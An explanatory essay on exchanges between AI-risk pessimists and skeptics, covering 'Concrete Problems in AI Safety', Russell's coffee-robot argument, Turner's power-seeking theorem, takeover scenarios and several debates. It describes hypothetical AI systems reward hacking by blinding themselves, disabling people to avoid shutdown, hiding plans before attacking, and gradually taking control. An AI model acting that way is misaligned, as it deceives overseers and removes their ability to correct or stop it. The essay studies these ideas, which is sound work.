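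### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers were Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei, who had commented on a draft of Karnofsky's critique in 2012. In June 2016 all four were among the authors of a paper that took a very different approach from MIRI's. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, described five ways in which an office-cleaning robot could go wrong:

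- *Side effects*: it knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way to clean.
- *Reward hacking*: its designers reward it when it sees no mess, so it switches off its own vision.
- *Scalable oversight*: it can't ask people about every object it might throw away, so it has to learn from a few answers that candy wrappers are trash and cellphones are not.
- *Safe exploration*: it experiments with ways of mopping and puts the wet mop in an electrical outlet.
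- *Distributional shift*: it takes habits that were safe in an office onto a factory floor.

Some of these problems were smaller versions of old worries. In his reply to Karnofsky, Yudkowsky had said that AIXI, a mathematical design for an ideal AI, would kill its users and seize control of its reward button. Researchers could build and test a robot that makes the same kind of mistake by blinding itself to avoid seeing dirt.

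The vase example shows why these problems are hard. A robot penalized for any difference between the room now and the room when it started would try to stop everyone else from changing anything. You could instead compare the room with how it would look if the robot had stood still, but standing still may not be safe if the robot is carrying a heavy box. You could also penalize *empowerment*, a measure of how precisely the robot's actions control what happens next. But a button that cuts off power to a million homes adds very little empowerment, because the robot can only press it or not. The penalty might also lead the robot to smash the vase now to remove its option of breaking it later.

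In "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", Amodei and colleagues agreed with skeptics that talking about superintelligence can lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision", and cited two works by critics who had said so. But they didn't say this complaint was why they wrote the paper, and they gave other reasons for studying accidents, including the rise of reinforcement learning and the trend toward giving AI systems more autonomy.

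People worried about AI were also reaching the same conclusion independently of the skeptics. Open Philanthropy's advisers strongly agreed that MIRI's theoretical work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. MIRI had announced a second research program, on machine learning, a month before "Concrete Problems" came out. The success of deep learning probably explains most of this change in research. The critics may have influenced how Amodei and colleagues presented the problems more than which ones they chose.

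Researchers were still discussing the list in 2024. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) calls it "commonly cited" but argues that frameworks like it overlook important parts of real cases. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) discusses it alongside a newer list that adds monitoring and the security of the wider systems that AI operates in. Reward hacking has also become a practical problem, as the agents in the Hugging Face attack showed.

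### Would a coffee robot kill you?

In 2019 LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued in "Don't Fear the Terminator", a short article in *Scientific American*, that intelligence doesn't create a drive to dominate "any more than horns do". LeCun shared it on Facebook, and *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records the argument that followed.

Russell asked readers to imagine a robot that is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch it off, and the robot has a button that would switch off the person. However small the risk of being switched off, the robot's best plan includes pressing the button, because it can't fetch coffee if it is off. It needs no hatred or survival instinct to do so.

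LeCun replied that engineers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a powerful machine such a goal without safeguards. He said they could correct the goal when problems appeared, and build other machines to stop any that went rogue. Zador compared killing the person to answering "find two numbers that add up to 4" with 642 and −638, a correct answer that few people would give. He said a robot powerful enough to kill everyone could just as easily put a force field around its off switch. Russell answered that he also wants to avoid a robot nobody can switch off.

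Russell then cited Facebook, LeCun's employer, which had stopped maximizing clicks because that turned out to be the wrong goal. He argued that this showed clever engineers do give powerful systems bad goals. LeCun said this was unremarkable, since the company had noticed the side effects and changed the goal. The example supports both of them, because it shows that people choose bad goals and can sometimes fix them. It doesn't show whether they could fix one in a machine smarter than they were.

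The two sides agreed on more than their tone suggested. LeCun accepted that nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed goal and that people must be able to update it. Bengio, mediating, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not willing to take the remaining risk.

Alex Turner later reviewed the thread in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* and doubted that anyone had significantly changed their mind. But his own December 2019 blog post on the same question linked to the thread and presented a mathematical result about when agents seek power. The paper, *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), aims to "clarify this discussion" and cites LeCun and Zador's article.

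This is good evidence that the dispute shaped how they presented the work. The dispute probably didn't start the work, because Turner was already studying how to limit an agent's side effects, one of the five problems from 2016.

### The theorem in miniature

Suppose an agent can turn left or right. Left leads to a single end state, A. Right leads to a fork, where it can choose between B and C. The agent cares only about where it ends up. If you draw a random reward for each end state in the same way, each is equally likely to have the highest one, so:

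*chance that right is best = chance that B or C has the highest reward = 2/3*

You can get the same answer by swapping rewards. In any case where A has the highest reward, left is best. Swapping the rewards of A and B gives a case where right is best, and so does swapping those of A and C. So two cases favor right for every one that favors left. Turner and colleagues prove that similar symmetries have this effect in much more complicated environments.

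If A means "switched off", and B and C are two things the agent could do if it stayed on, two thirds of the possible reward functions favor staying on. With 99 things to do instead of two, 99% would. This assumes the agent looks ahead. If it cared only about its next step, left and right would be equally likely to be best.

Turner and colleagues define *power* as how well an agent could do on average across many possible goals. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent that can reach only one end state has a power of 1/2, and one that can choose between two has a power of 2/3. An agent that keeps its options open usually has more power, but seeking power isn't always the best plan. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes an example in which one action leads to more power than another (3/4 versus 2/3) but is the better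 choice for only a third of reward functions.

One of the skeptics' complaints is that people expect machines to seek power only because they imagine machines as human. The theorem answers this complaint because it applies to an agent choosing between A, B and C, which has no human traits. Zador's force field would also count as seeking power, because it keeps the robot's options open.

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" doesn't answer LeCun's main reply, that engineers will choose the goal carefully. Its result covers most possible reward functions, but developers don't pick one at random. If they rewarded an agent only for being switched off, its best plan would be to switch itself off. Belrose and Pope found the same weakness in the counting argument about scheming.

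The theorem is also about *optimal* policies, the best possible plans for a given reward. Turner and colleagues left extending their theory to the policies that real systems learn for future work, and made no claim about when large-scale power-seeking might become plausible. Turner himself later doubted the step from "most reward functions favor staying on" to "most AI systems will resist being switched off".

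### The pessimists change their argument

While Turner was formalizing an old argument, other pessimists were replacing parts of it, as Adamczewski (2019) described in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*. *Superintelligence* had relied on one AI system suddenly getting so far ahead that nobody could stop it. The best-known illustrations also gave the machine a goal that it took very literally. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, for example, imagined a machine that turned the whole planet into computers to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture.

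Paul Christiano and Katja Grace argued that even without a sudden jump in AI capabilities, many misaligned systems could gradually take control of the future away from people. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, pictured many narrow AI systems, each providing a limited service, instead of one general agent. Others worried more about people misusing AI, or about AI making war between great powers more likely, neither of which requires misaligned AI.

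Researchers also changed their ideas about where bad goals come from. In the older stories, a programmer wrote down a goal and the machine followed it exactly. With deep learning, training shapes the system's behavior, and the system may learn something its developers never wrote down or wanted. A robot that learns to hide messes from its camera is a closer example of this worry than Minsky's machine.

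In 2012, years before prominent pessimists stopped relying on the sudden jump, at least one skeptic, Karnofsky, had objected that nobody seemed to have argued for it publicly. But the order of events is the only evidence that skeptics caused the change, and there are two good rival explanations. One is that deep learning had changed how everybody expected AI to develop. The other is that much of the scrutiny came from Bostrom's own colleagues. Adamczewski did his analysis while at the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom ran. Ben Garfinkel, another researcher there, examined the classic arguments at length in a podcast interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020).

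The arguments for the importance of AI safety have changed over time, and an optimist might suspect that pessimists picked their conclusion first and keep finding new reasons for it. *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, by the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo, considers other explanations. Critics may have misread the original arguments, or proponents may have stressed some beliefs too much, so that only the emphasis changed. Ngo thought explanations less innocent than these would be weak evidence against the importance of AI safety, and he doubted that any single explanation accounted for most of the change.

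People can reasonably replace a bad argument with a better one, but they should then check whether their confidence still makes sense. The expectation of a sudden jump in AI capabilities supported the claim that humanity gets only one chance, which Yampolskiy relied on against LeCun. If AI takes over gradually, people have more time to notice and correct mistakes. A pessimist who no longer expects a sudden jump but keeps the same p(doom) has to explain why that extra time wouldn't help.

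The optimists' case has changed too. Etzioni relied on superintelligence being far away, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor rely on AI diffusing slowly. These are different people, so nobody necessarily switched arguments, and the same may be true of many pessimists. Adamczewski suggested finding out which arguments motivate the people who work on AI risk, which would help to show whether they had switched.

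### Did skeptics bring about the experiments?

Researchers now spend much more effort looking for dangerous behavior in real models, as METR, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have done.

Skeptics such as Gus, who complained about thought experiments, had been asking for evidence like this for years. Karnofsky is the clearest case of a skeptic whose demand could have influenced research, because he later had money to spend. In 2012 he accused the Singularity Institute of wanting to bet the world on a complex theory without experiments. In 2016 Open Philanthropy wrote that safety research seemed most promising when closely tied to the most advanced work on AI capabilities. He may well have carried the same preference from one job to the other. But by 2016 he was a funder who was worried about AI risk himself, and neither document says that the critique led to the policy.

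There is even less evidence that skeptics prompted the later experiments. Skeptics were asking for demonstrations long before researchers had capable enough models to test. LeCun said in 2019 that nobody had a good design for a machine that could invent new strategies and pursue them in the real world, and that until somebody did, they were "arguing about the sex of angels". Once companies had built capable agents, they had their own reasons to test them. They needed to know what the agents would do before selling them, and laws such as California's SB 53 added to the pressure to test.

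The Forecasting Research Institute asked skeptics what results would change their minds, which is the first step in designing an experiment to persuade them. Even after an alarming finding by METR, the median skeptic would have put the risk at only 1%. METR's tests are much better suited to deciding whether a model is safe to release than to persuading skeptics such as LeCun.

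## What separated productive exchanges from unproductive ones?

A finding that leaves LeCun unmoved can still be useful to other people, and so can an argument. Opponents seldom concede to each other, so anyone who counts only conversions will judge nearly every exchange a failure. An exchange is productive if it leads to at least one of these:

- somebody changes their view for a good reason
- the two sides agree on what they disagree about
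- they make a prediction that events can test
- somebody starts new research because of it

By this standard, four well-known exchanges between 2021 and 2026 went very differently, although they involved overlapping people and many of the same arguments.

### Five opponents write an article

"AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology" happened to come out two weeks apart in April 2025, and their authors soon debated each other. Kapoor debated Kokotajlo and Lifland, and Narayanan debated Kokotajlo separately. Scott Alexander, another co-author of "AI 2027", wrote a long reply to Narayanan and Kapoor.

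Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in AI as Normal Technology that Alexander had replied in good faith but mostly talked past them. For example, he argued that there was no reason for evolution on the savanna to have made people as good at forecasting as anything could be. They had already argued that human ability depends more on tools than on biology, so they could not tell which of their claims he was rejecting. They decided against a point-by-point answer because they expected to talk past him in turn.

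Narayanan and Kapoor preferred moderated conversations, and had taken part in eight to ten of them within a year. In that format, people can correct a misunderstanding as soon as it comes up, and they find it easier to ask stupid questions if they know somebody will edit the conversation before publication. Even so, the "AI 2027" side kept asking what the world would look like in 2035 or 2045, and considered it a defect that Narayanan and Kapoor had no scenario to offer. Narayanan and Kapoor think such scenarios are meaningful only to people who already expect superintelligence.

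In July 2025 Kapoor attended a two-day workshop with Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote "AI 2027", and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini. They looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and, to their surprise, found none. Carlini then drafted a joint article, which Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen, Narayanan and Kapoor rewrote until all of them accepted it. Asterisk published it that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

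The article defines *strong AGI* as AI that can learn, adapt, work on its own and coordinate at least as well as the best humans, and do virtually everything people do, but faster and cheaper. All five agreed that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists. They also agreed that if companies build and deploy strong AGI within a decade, it won't be normal at all. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that their view would then have failed, and people in this debate rarely say so plainly what would prove them wrong.

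The article has eleven points of agreement, and on several of them the authors also explain where they part ways.

| Subject | What they agreed | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | AI may beat experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028 | How big the gap is between high scores and real work |
| Reliability | In 2029 AI may still be unable to book a flight dependably | Whether fixing this takes under ten years or much longer |
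| Strong AGI | It probably won't arrive before 2029 | Whether a lab could build it without slow feedback from the real world |
| Alignment | Nobody has solved it, so people should treat every system as possibly misaligned | Whether other controls would work on strong AGI |
| Self-improvement | A secret burst of rapid progress would be dangerous | Whether AI that improves itself would become superintelligent |

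They also agreed that AI should not have autonomous control of things like nuclear weapons or data centers. They supported independent audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government.

Some of this agreement was easy to reach, because a prediction that AI "may" beat experts or "may" fail to book a flight can't be proved wrong. The article also deals mostly with the years before 2029, and neither side expected strong AGI, the event they disagree about, to arrive that early. The three "AI 2027" authors gave median dates for it of 2030, 2033 and 2035.

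One of their firmer forecasts has done badly. All five expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. A year after the article came out, Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, as Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #196*. OpenAI's model had already solved Navier-Stokes, which weakens the possible objections that Alpoge is human or that mathematics isn't quite science. The optimists and pessimists both seem to have been wrong, so their agreement on a claim doesn't make it reliable.

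Nobody reported changing their mind about the long term. The authors produced an agreed account of their disagreement and a plan to develop measurements that would show early on which side was right. When one reader asked what evidence from the next two or three years would change each side's mind most, the authors had no detailed answer yet but said they were working on the measurements.

### Yudkowsky and Christiano make a bet

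*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from modest abilities to superhuman ones, and pessimists have long argued about how quickly it will happen. Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson about it in 2008. Hanson expected a gradual change, like the agricultural and industrial revolutions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

Paul Christiano defended a gradual takeoff in a 2018 essay. In September 2021 Yudkowsky went through the essay passage by passage in an online chat, and the two then argued about it. MIRI (2021) published the transcript that November.

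Christiano had defined a slow takeoff precisely, as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The four-year doubling would require growth averaging about 19% a year, several times the usual rate. He described the opposing view as growth jumping from 3% a year to 3,000% without a period at 30% in between.

In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky was happy to use Christiano's definition but complained that it missed "the Other's real viewpoint". It measured the economy, which he thought would barely have time to react. He expected growth to stay at about 5% until everybody suddenly fell over dead, so there would never be a year of 3,000% growth.

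Christiano and Yudkowsky mainly disagreed about whether AI slightly worse than a world-changing system would have nearly as large an effect. Christiano thought it would. Yudkowsky answered that chimpanzees have most of what a human brain has, but they don't get a tenth of the way to the Moon. He also argued that an AI able to hide 95% of its plans would wait to attack until it could hide all of them. Christiano had argued that evolution wasn't trying to make chimpanzees useful, whereas companies want every version of their AI to be useful. Yudkowsky thought this showed only that AI might develop differently from brains, not that its effects would grow smoothly.

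Yudkowsky also noted evidence against his own view, recording "an iota of evidence for Paul over Eliezer" in October. In November he brought up a result that he thought would refute Christiano's view if true (a later transcript in the series).

Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding anything to bet on. Yudkowsky suggested that the economy was more likely to double in four years if Christiano was right, but Yudkowsky would win that bet only when the world was about to end, so he could hardly collect. They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, put the chance that AI would win a gold medal by the 2025 contest at 8% and recorded Yudkowsky's estimate as at least 16%.

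The likelihood ratio shows how much either result should affect an observer's trust in them:

*if AI wins gold: 0.16 ÷ 0.08 = 2 in Yudkowsky's favor*

*if it doesn't: 0.92 ÷ 0.84 ≈ 1.1 in Christiano's favor*

An observer who had trusted Yudkowsky and Christiano equally would shift to 67% in favor of Yudkowsky after a gold medal, or 52% in favor of Christiano without one. Christiano thought it would also be reasonable to shift less, because neither of them had considered the question very carefully.

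He also wrote down how a gold medal would change his forecasts. He would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and of a sudden takeoff from 30% to about 50%.

Yudkowsky and Christiano had left the deadline unclear. Yudkowsky had spoken of the end of 2025, while Christiano meant the contest that July. Before the contest, Christiano used the prediction market Manifold (*Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*) to post detailed terms for conceding. The developer had to build the system before July 15, the system would get no partial credit, and the developer couldn't make a hundred attempts and report the best one.

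On July 19, 2025, OpenAI announced a gold-medal performance on the International Math Olympiad under the same rules as human contestants, with two 4.5-hour sessions and no internet (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*). Christiano confirmed that the prediction had come true.

Yudkowsky won the bet, but the result is weak evidence about takeoff. Christiano had pointed out in 2022 that few people had invested in getting AI to prove theorems, so there was no trend to extend and the bet couldn't test whether progress is smooth. Yudkowsky had also put the chance as low as 16%, which was closer than Christiano's 8% but not a confident prediction of what happened. By the end, one reader of Christiano's post had "lost track of what the actual generating models of this disagreement were".

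Still, the exchange produced a prediction that came true on schedule, and Christiano, who lost, had said in advance what he would learn from losing. He now expects powerful AI much sooner than he did then, though he attributes this to more recent evidence.

### The Munk Debate

On June 22, 2023, a Canadian foundation held a debate before a live audience on whether AI research and development poses an existential threat. Bengio and Tegmark argued that it does, and LeCun and Mitchell argued that it doesn't. Each gave a six-minute opening statement and a short rebuttal. They then talked for about 40 minutes before making closing statements.

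LeCun compared the risk of extinction to the risk from an asteroid, and Mitchell called the other side's fears "ungrounded speculation". The two only had to defeat the motion, so their reasons didn't have to agree, and a listener could vote with them without deciding which of them to believe. If Mitchell was right that AI would stay below human level for a long time, LeCun's assurance that engineers would make superhuman AI docile was unnecessary.

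Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it, and 92% said the debate might change their minds. Afterward the voting system failed, and the organizers asked for votes by email. Accounts of the result vary between 61% and 63% in favor, and it isn't clear how many people replied. Those who did may have differed from the people who voted in the hall.

Even an accurate count would be a poor measure of who argued better. The supporters of the motion had twice as many people to lose, so their share would fall if both sides were equally persuasive. Suppose the same fraction *x* of each side switched:

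*new support = 67 − 67x + 33x = 67 − 34x*

Support falls to 63% if *x* is 12% and to 61% if *x* is 18%. LeCun and Mitchell could therefore claim to have won without being any more persuasive than Bengio and Tegmark.

The debate showed a broad audience that well-known scientists disagree about extinction, which may have had some value. But the four debaters didn't agree on how to describe their disagreement or on a prediction that would test it. Mitchell later accepted that existential risk was possible, though it isn't known whether the debate contributed to that.

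### Pinker and Alexander exchange letters

Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander had already argued in a 2022 group email discussion about whether larger language models would overcome GPT-3's failures. Pinker was more impressed by GPT-3's blunders and Alexander by its abilities, according to *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* (2022). In that discussion, Alexander predicted that larger models would learn to add one trophy to two.

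Pinker's public comments became harsher. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes him as writing that people worried about extinction share "a bad epistemic habit (not to mention membership)" with parts of the rationalist and effective altruist communities. The habit he criticized, building long chains of abstract reasoning on dubious assumptions, is a fair subject for argument, but the remark about membership frames the disagreement as a matter of status.

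On September 20, 2026, Alexander wrote on X that Pinker had "done enough calling us paranoid and preposterous", and challenged him to a public debate with money on the outcome. He also accused Pinker of spreading "dirty" attacks, such as the claims that people fear AI only because they are male and that their unconventional lifestyles make them untrustworthy.

Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*. He wrote that formal debates are a spectator sport in which zingers and the choice of audience affect the result, and that bets should be about "verifiable predictions, not audience persuasion". In the only such debate he had done, which his side won, Malcolm Gladwell opened by calling his hair effeminate. The Munk Debate is good evidence for his point about audience votes.

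He apologized for any unintended offense and praised Alexander's brilliance and integrity. But he denied calling Alexander names, and stood by his claim that most extinction scenarios are preposterous. He wrote that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person. That is true, but it doesn't answer the whole accusation, since a claim that people believe something because they are male is about the people.

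Alexander's reply on October 6 was partly an argument and partly a quarrel. He agreed that live debates are bad for finding the truth, but said he "didn't propose a debate in order to seek truth". He considered Pinker's writing on AI dishonorable, and said he had suggested a debate because California law doesn't allow duels. He added that it would be satisfying to read Pinker's writing back to him on stage and watch him squirm.

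Alexander quoted Pinker's points before answering them, so readers could check whether he was being fair. He answered the objection that intelligence isn't a single quantity by saying that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that his case requires nothing more philosophical than that. He added that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern Pinker has written about. Researchers have found something similar in rats and primates, and the AI models that translate best also tend to be the best at writing sonnets and forecasting.

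This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks "more intelligent" has no meaning for machines. It doesn't answer Pinker's point about observation and experiment, since a model could outperform people on every test and still need months of experiments to design a weapon.

Pinker's *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) answered at much greater length on November 23. He titled the first part "Really? Really?", the question Alexander had wanted to ask him on stage. He opened with the ending of "AI 2027" in which an AI kills nearly everybody with biological weapons, and reminded readers that 2027, the year "AI 2027" gave as most likely, was about six weeks away. The passage he quoted puts the killing in mid-2030, but a reader could easily think it was predicted for 2027.

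Pinker also attacked Alexander's p(doom), which Alexander has put at between one in five and one in three. Pinker wrote that such numbers are "moods with decimal points" (quoted in Robbins, 2026, *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*). Surveys partly support him, since small changes in wording or answer format produce different estimates. However, someone who calls a scenario preposterous is also estimating its likelihood, but without giving a number that anyone can check.

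Robbins wrote her account as a joke, awarding points in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand, but she noticed agreement that the two men had done little to point out. Both think AI is dangerous and want governments to regulate it, and neither wants to ban it. Pinker's safeguards include making companies liable for the harm they cause.

The overlap is smaller than Robbins suggests. By her own account, Alexander wants limits on computing power and sees only two acceptable futures, one in which alignment research succeeds and one in which people permanently ban minds smarter than their own. Mowshowitz notes that Alexander also supports a global pause. Pinker and Alexander could probably agree on many rules for today's AI while disagreeing about superintelligence. Five co-authors, including Kokotajlo and Narayanan, reached a similar position and wrote it down together. Pinker and Alexander did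 not do this, and a satirist identified their common ground instead.

Four days after his second letter, Pinker questioned extinction estimates again on a podcast (Shermer, 2026, *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up*). The letters made both men's arguments easier to find, but by early December they hadn't led either man to announce a change of mind or a new bet.

### Which conditions made the difference?

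The table compares the four exchanges with the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week project for skeptics and worriers.

| | Common Ground | Yudkowsky and Christiano | Munk Debate | Pinker and Alexander | Forecasting project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audience during the exchange | Almost none | A few colleagues | A voting crowd | The public | Organizers |
| Format | Workshop, then shared drafts | Online chat | Timed speeches and discussion | Open letters | Forum and video calls |
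| Joint text | Yes | No | No | No | No, the organizers wrote it |
| Agreed definitions | Yes | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| Written predictions | Yes, mostly loose | Yes, with odds | No | No | Yes, with odds |
| Could state the other's case | Yes | Disputed | Little sign of it | Disputed | Yes, organizers checked |
| Main product | Agreed account of the disagreement | A prediction that came true | Publicity | Clearer arguments | Agreed account and dated cruxes |

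Four exchanges are far too few to separate the effects of six conditions, but two comparisons involve some of the same people. Narayanan and Kapoor felt that Alexander's essay talked past them, yet within months they were writing an article with three of his co-authors, who had defended the same scenario. Pinker and Alexander produced a testable disagreement when they argued by email in 2022, but mostly grievances when they argued in public in 2026. Both comparisons suggest that format matters as well as belief, though other differences could explain the results. Alexander may argue differently from his co-authors, and by 2026 he and Pinker had accumulated four more years of annoyance.

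Privacy probably helps because people can admit confusion without embarrassing themselves. The privacy doesn't have to be permanent, since MIRI published the chat between Yudkowsky and Christiano, and the two men made their bet in public. An audience seems to do the most harm when it is choosing a winner, because conceding a good point then helps the other side win.

When opponents write together, neither can describe the other's view unfairly, because both must approve every sentence. But the easiest way to get everyone's approval is to make a sentence vaguer, for example by forecasting only that something is "possible". Christiano and Yudkowsky avoided this by each giving his own number instead of agreeing on one. A joint article in which each side added its own odds to every forecast would describe both views fairly and keep the forecasts precise.

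Definitions help only if they fit what both sides care about. Christiano clearly defined a slow takeoff in terms of economic growth, but Yudkowsky thought AI would have almost no visible effect on the economy until it was too late. "Strong AGI" worked better because both sides could say what they would conclude if it arrived.

### Would better conditions change more minds?

Psychologists have more experience with joint research between people who disagree. In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported that people's day-to-day happiness stopped rising once their income reached about $75,000 a year. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth found that it kept rising. Kahneman and Killingsworth then analyzed Killingsworth's data together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as mediator. In 2023 they reported that happiness levels off with income among roughly the unhappiest fifth of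 people but keeps rising for everyone else.

They could settle the matter because they had data they both trusted. Collaborations of this kind often achieve less, as the survey of former adversaries found.

The forecasting project met most of these conditions, but the two sides still ended up far apart, so good conditions aren't enough to make people agree about extinction. The participants did learn where they disagreed and which events by 2030 would matter to them, which makes the project productive on two of the four measures.

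Writing a joint article might have helped them a little, but they would still have lacked the kind of data that let Kahneman and Killingsworth settle their disagreement. "Common Ground" had the same problem and dealt with it by focusing mostly on the next few years.

How participants were selected may explain much of the rest. The forecasting project recruited people because they were far apart, whereas "Common Ground" was written by people who chose to work together. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the label "AI skeptics", saying that people who compare AI to electricity could be called that only in the Silicon Valley bubble. They may have been closer to Kokotajlo from the start than Pinker is to Alexander, though Pinker writes that he and Alexander "agree on almost everything".

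Friendly conversations have the same problem. The writer Richard Hanania says that a private email discussion with Pinker and an interview with Robin Hanson shifted his views on AI risk "quite a bit" (Hanania, in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*). The discussion with Pinker began after Hanania published an article on the diminishing returns to intelligence, so he may already have been leaning towards optimism. He also knew two prominent optimists personally, and might have become more pessimistic if his friends had been pessimists.

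Researchers could run a fair test by recruiting pairs of opponents whose views are equally far apart and randomly assigning each pair to write an article together or exchange open letters. They could ask each person to explain the other's view, and check months later whether anyone's forecasts had changed. With enough pairs, they could find out how much of the success of "Common Ground" came from the method and how much from the people who agreed to try it.
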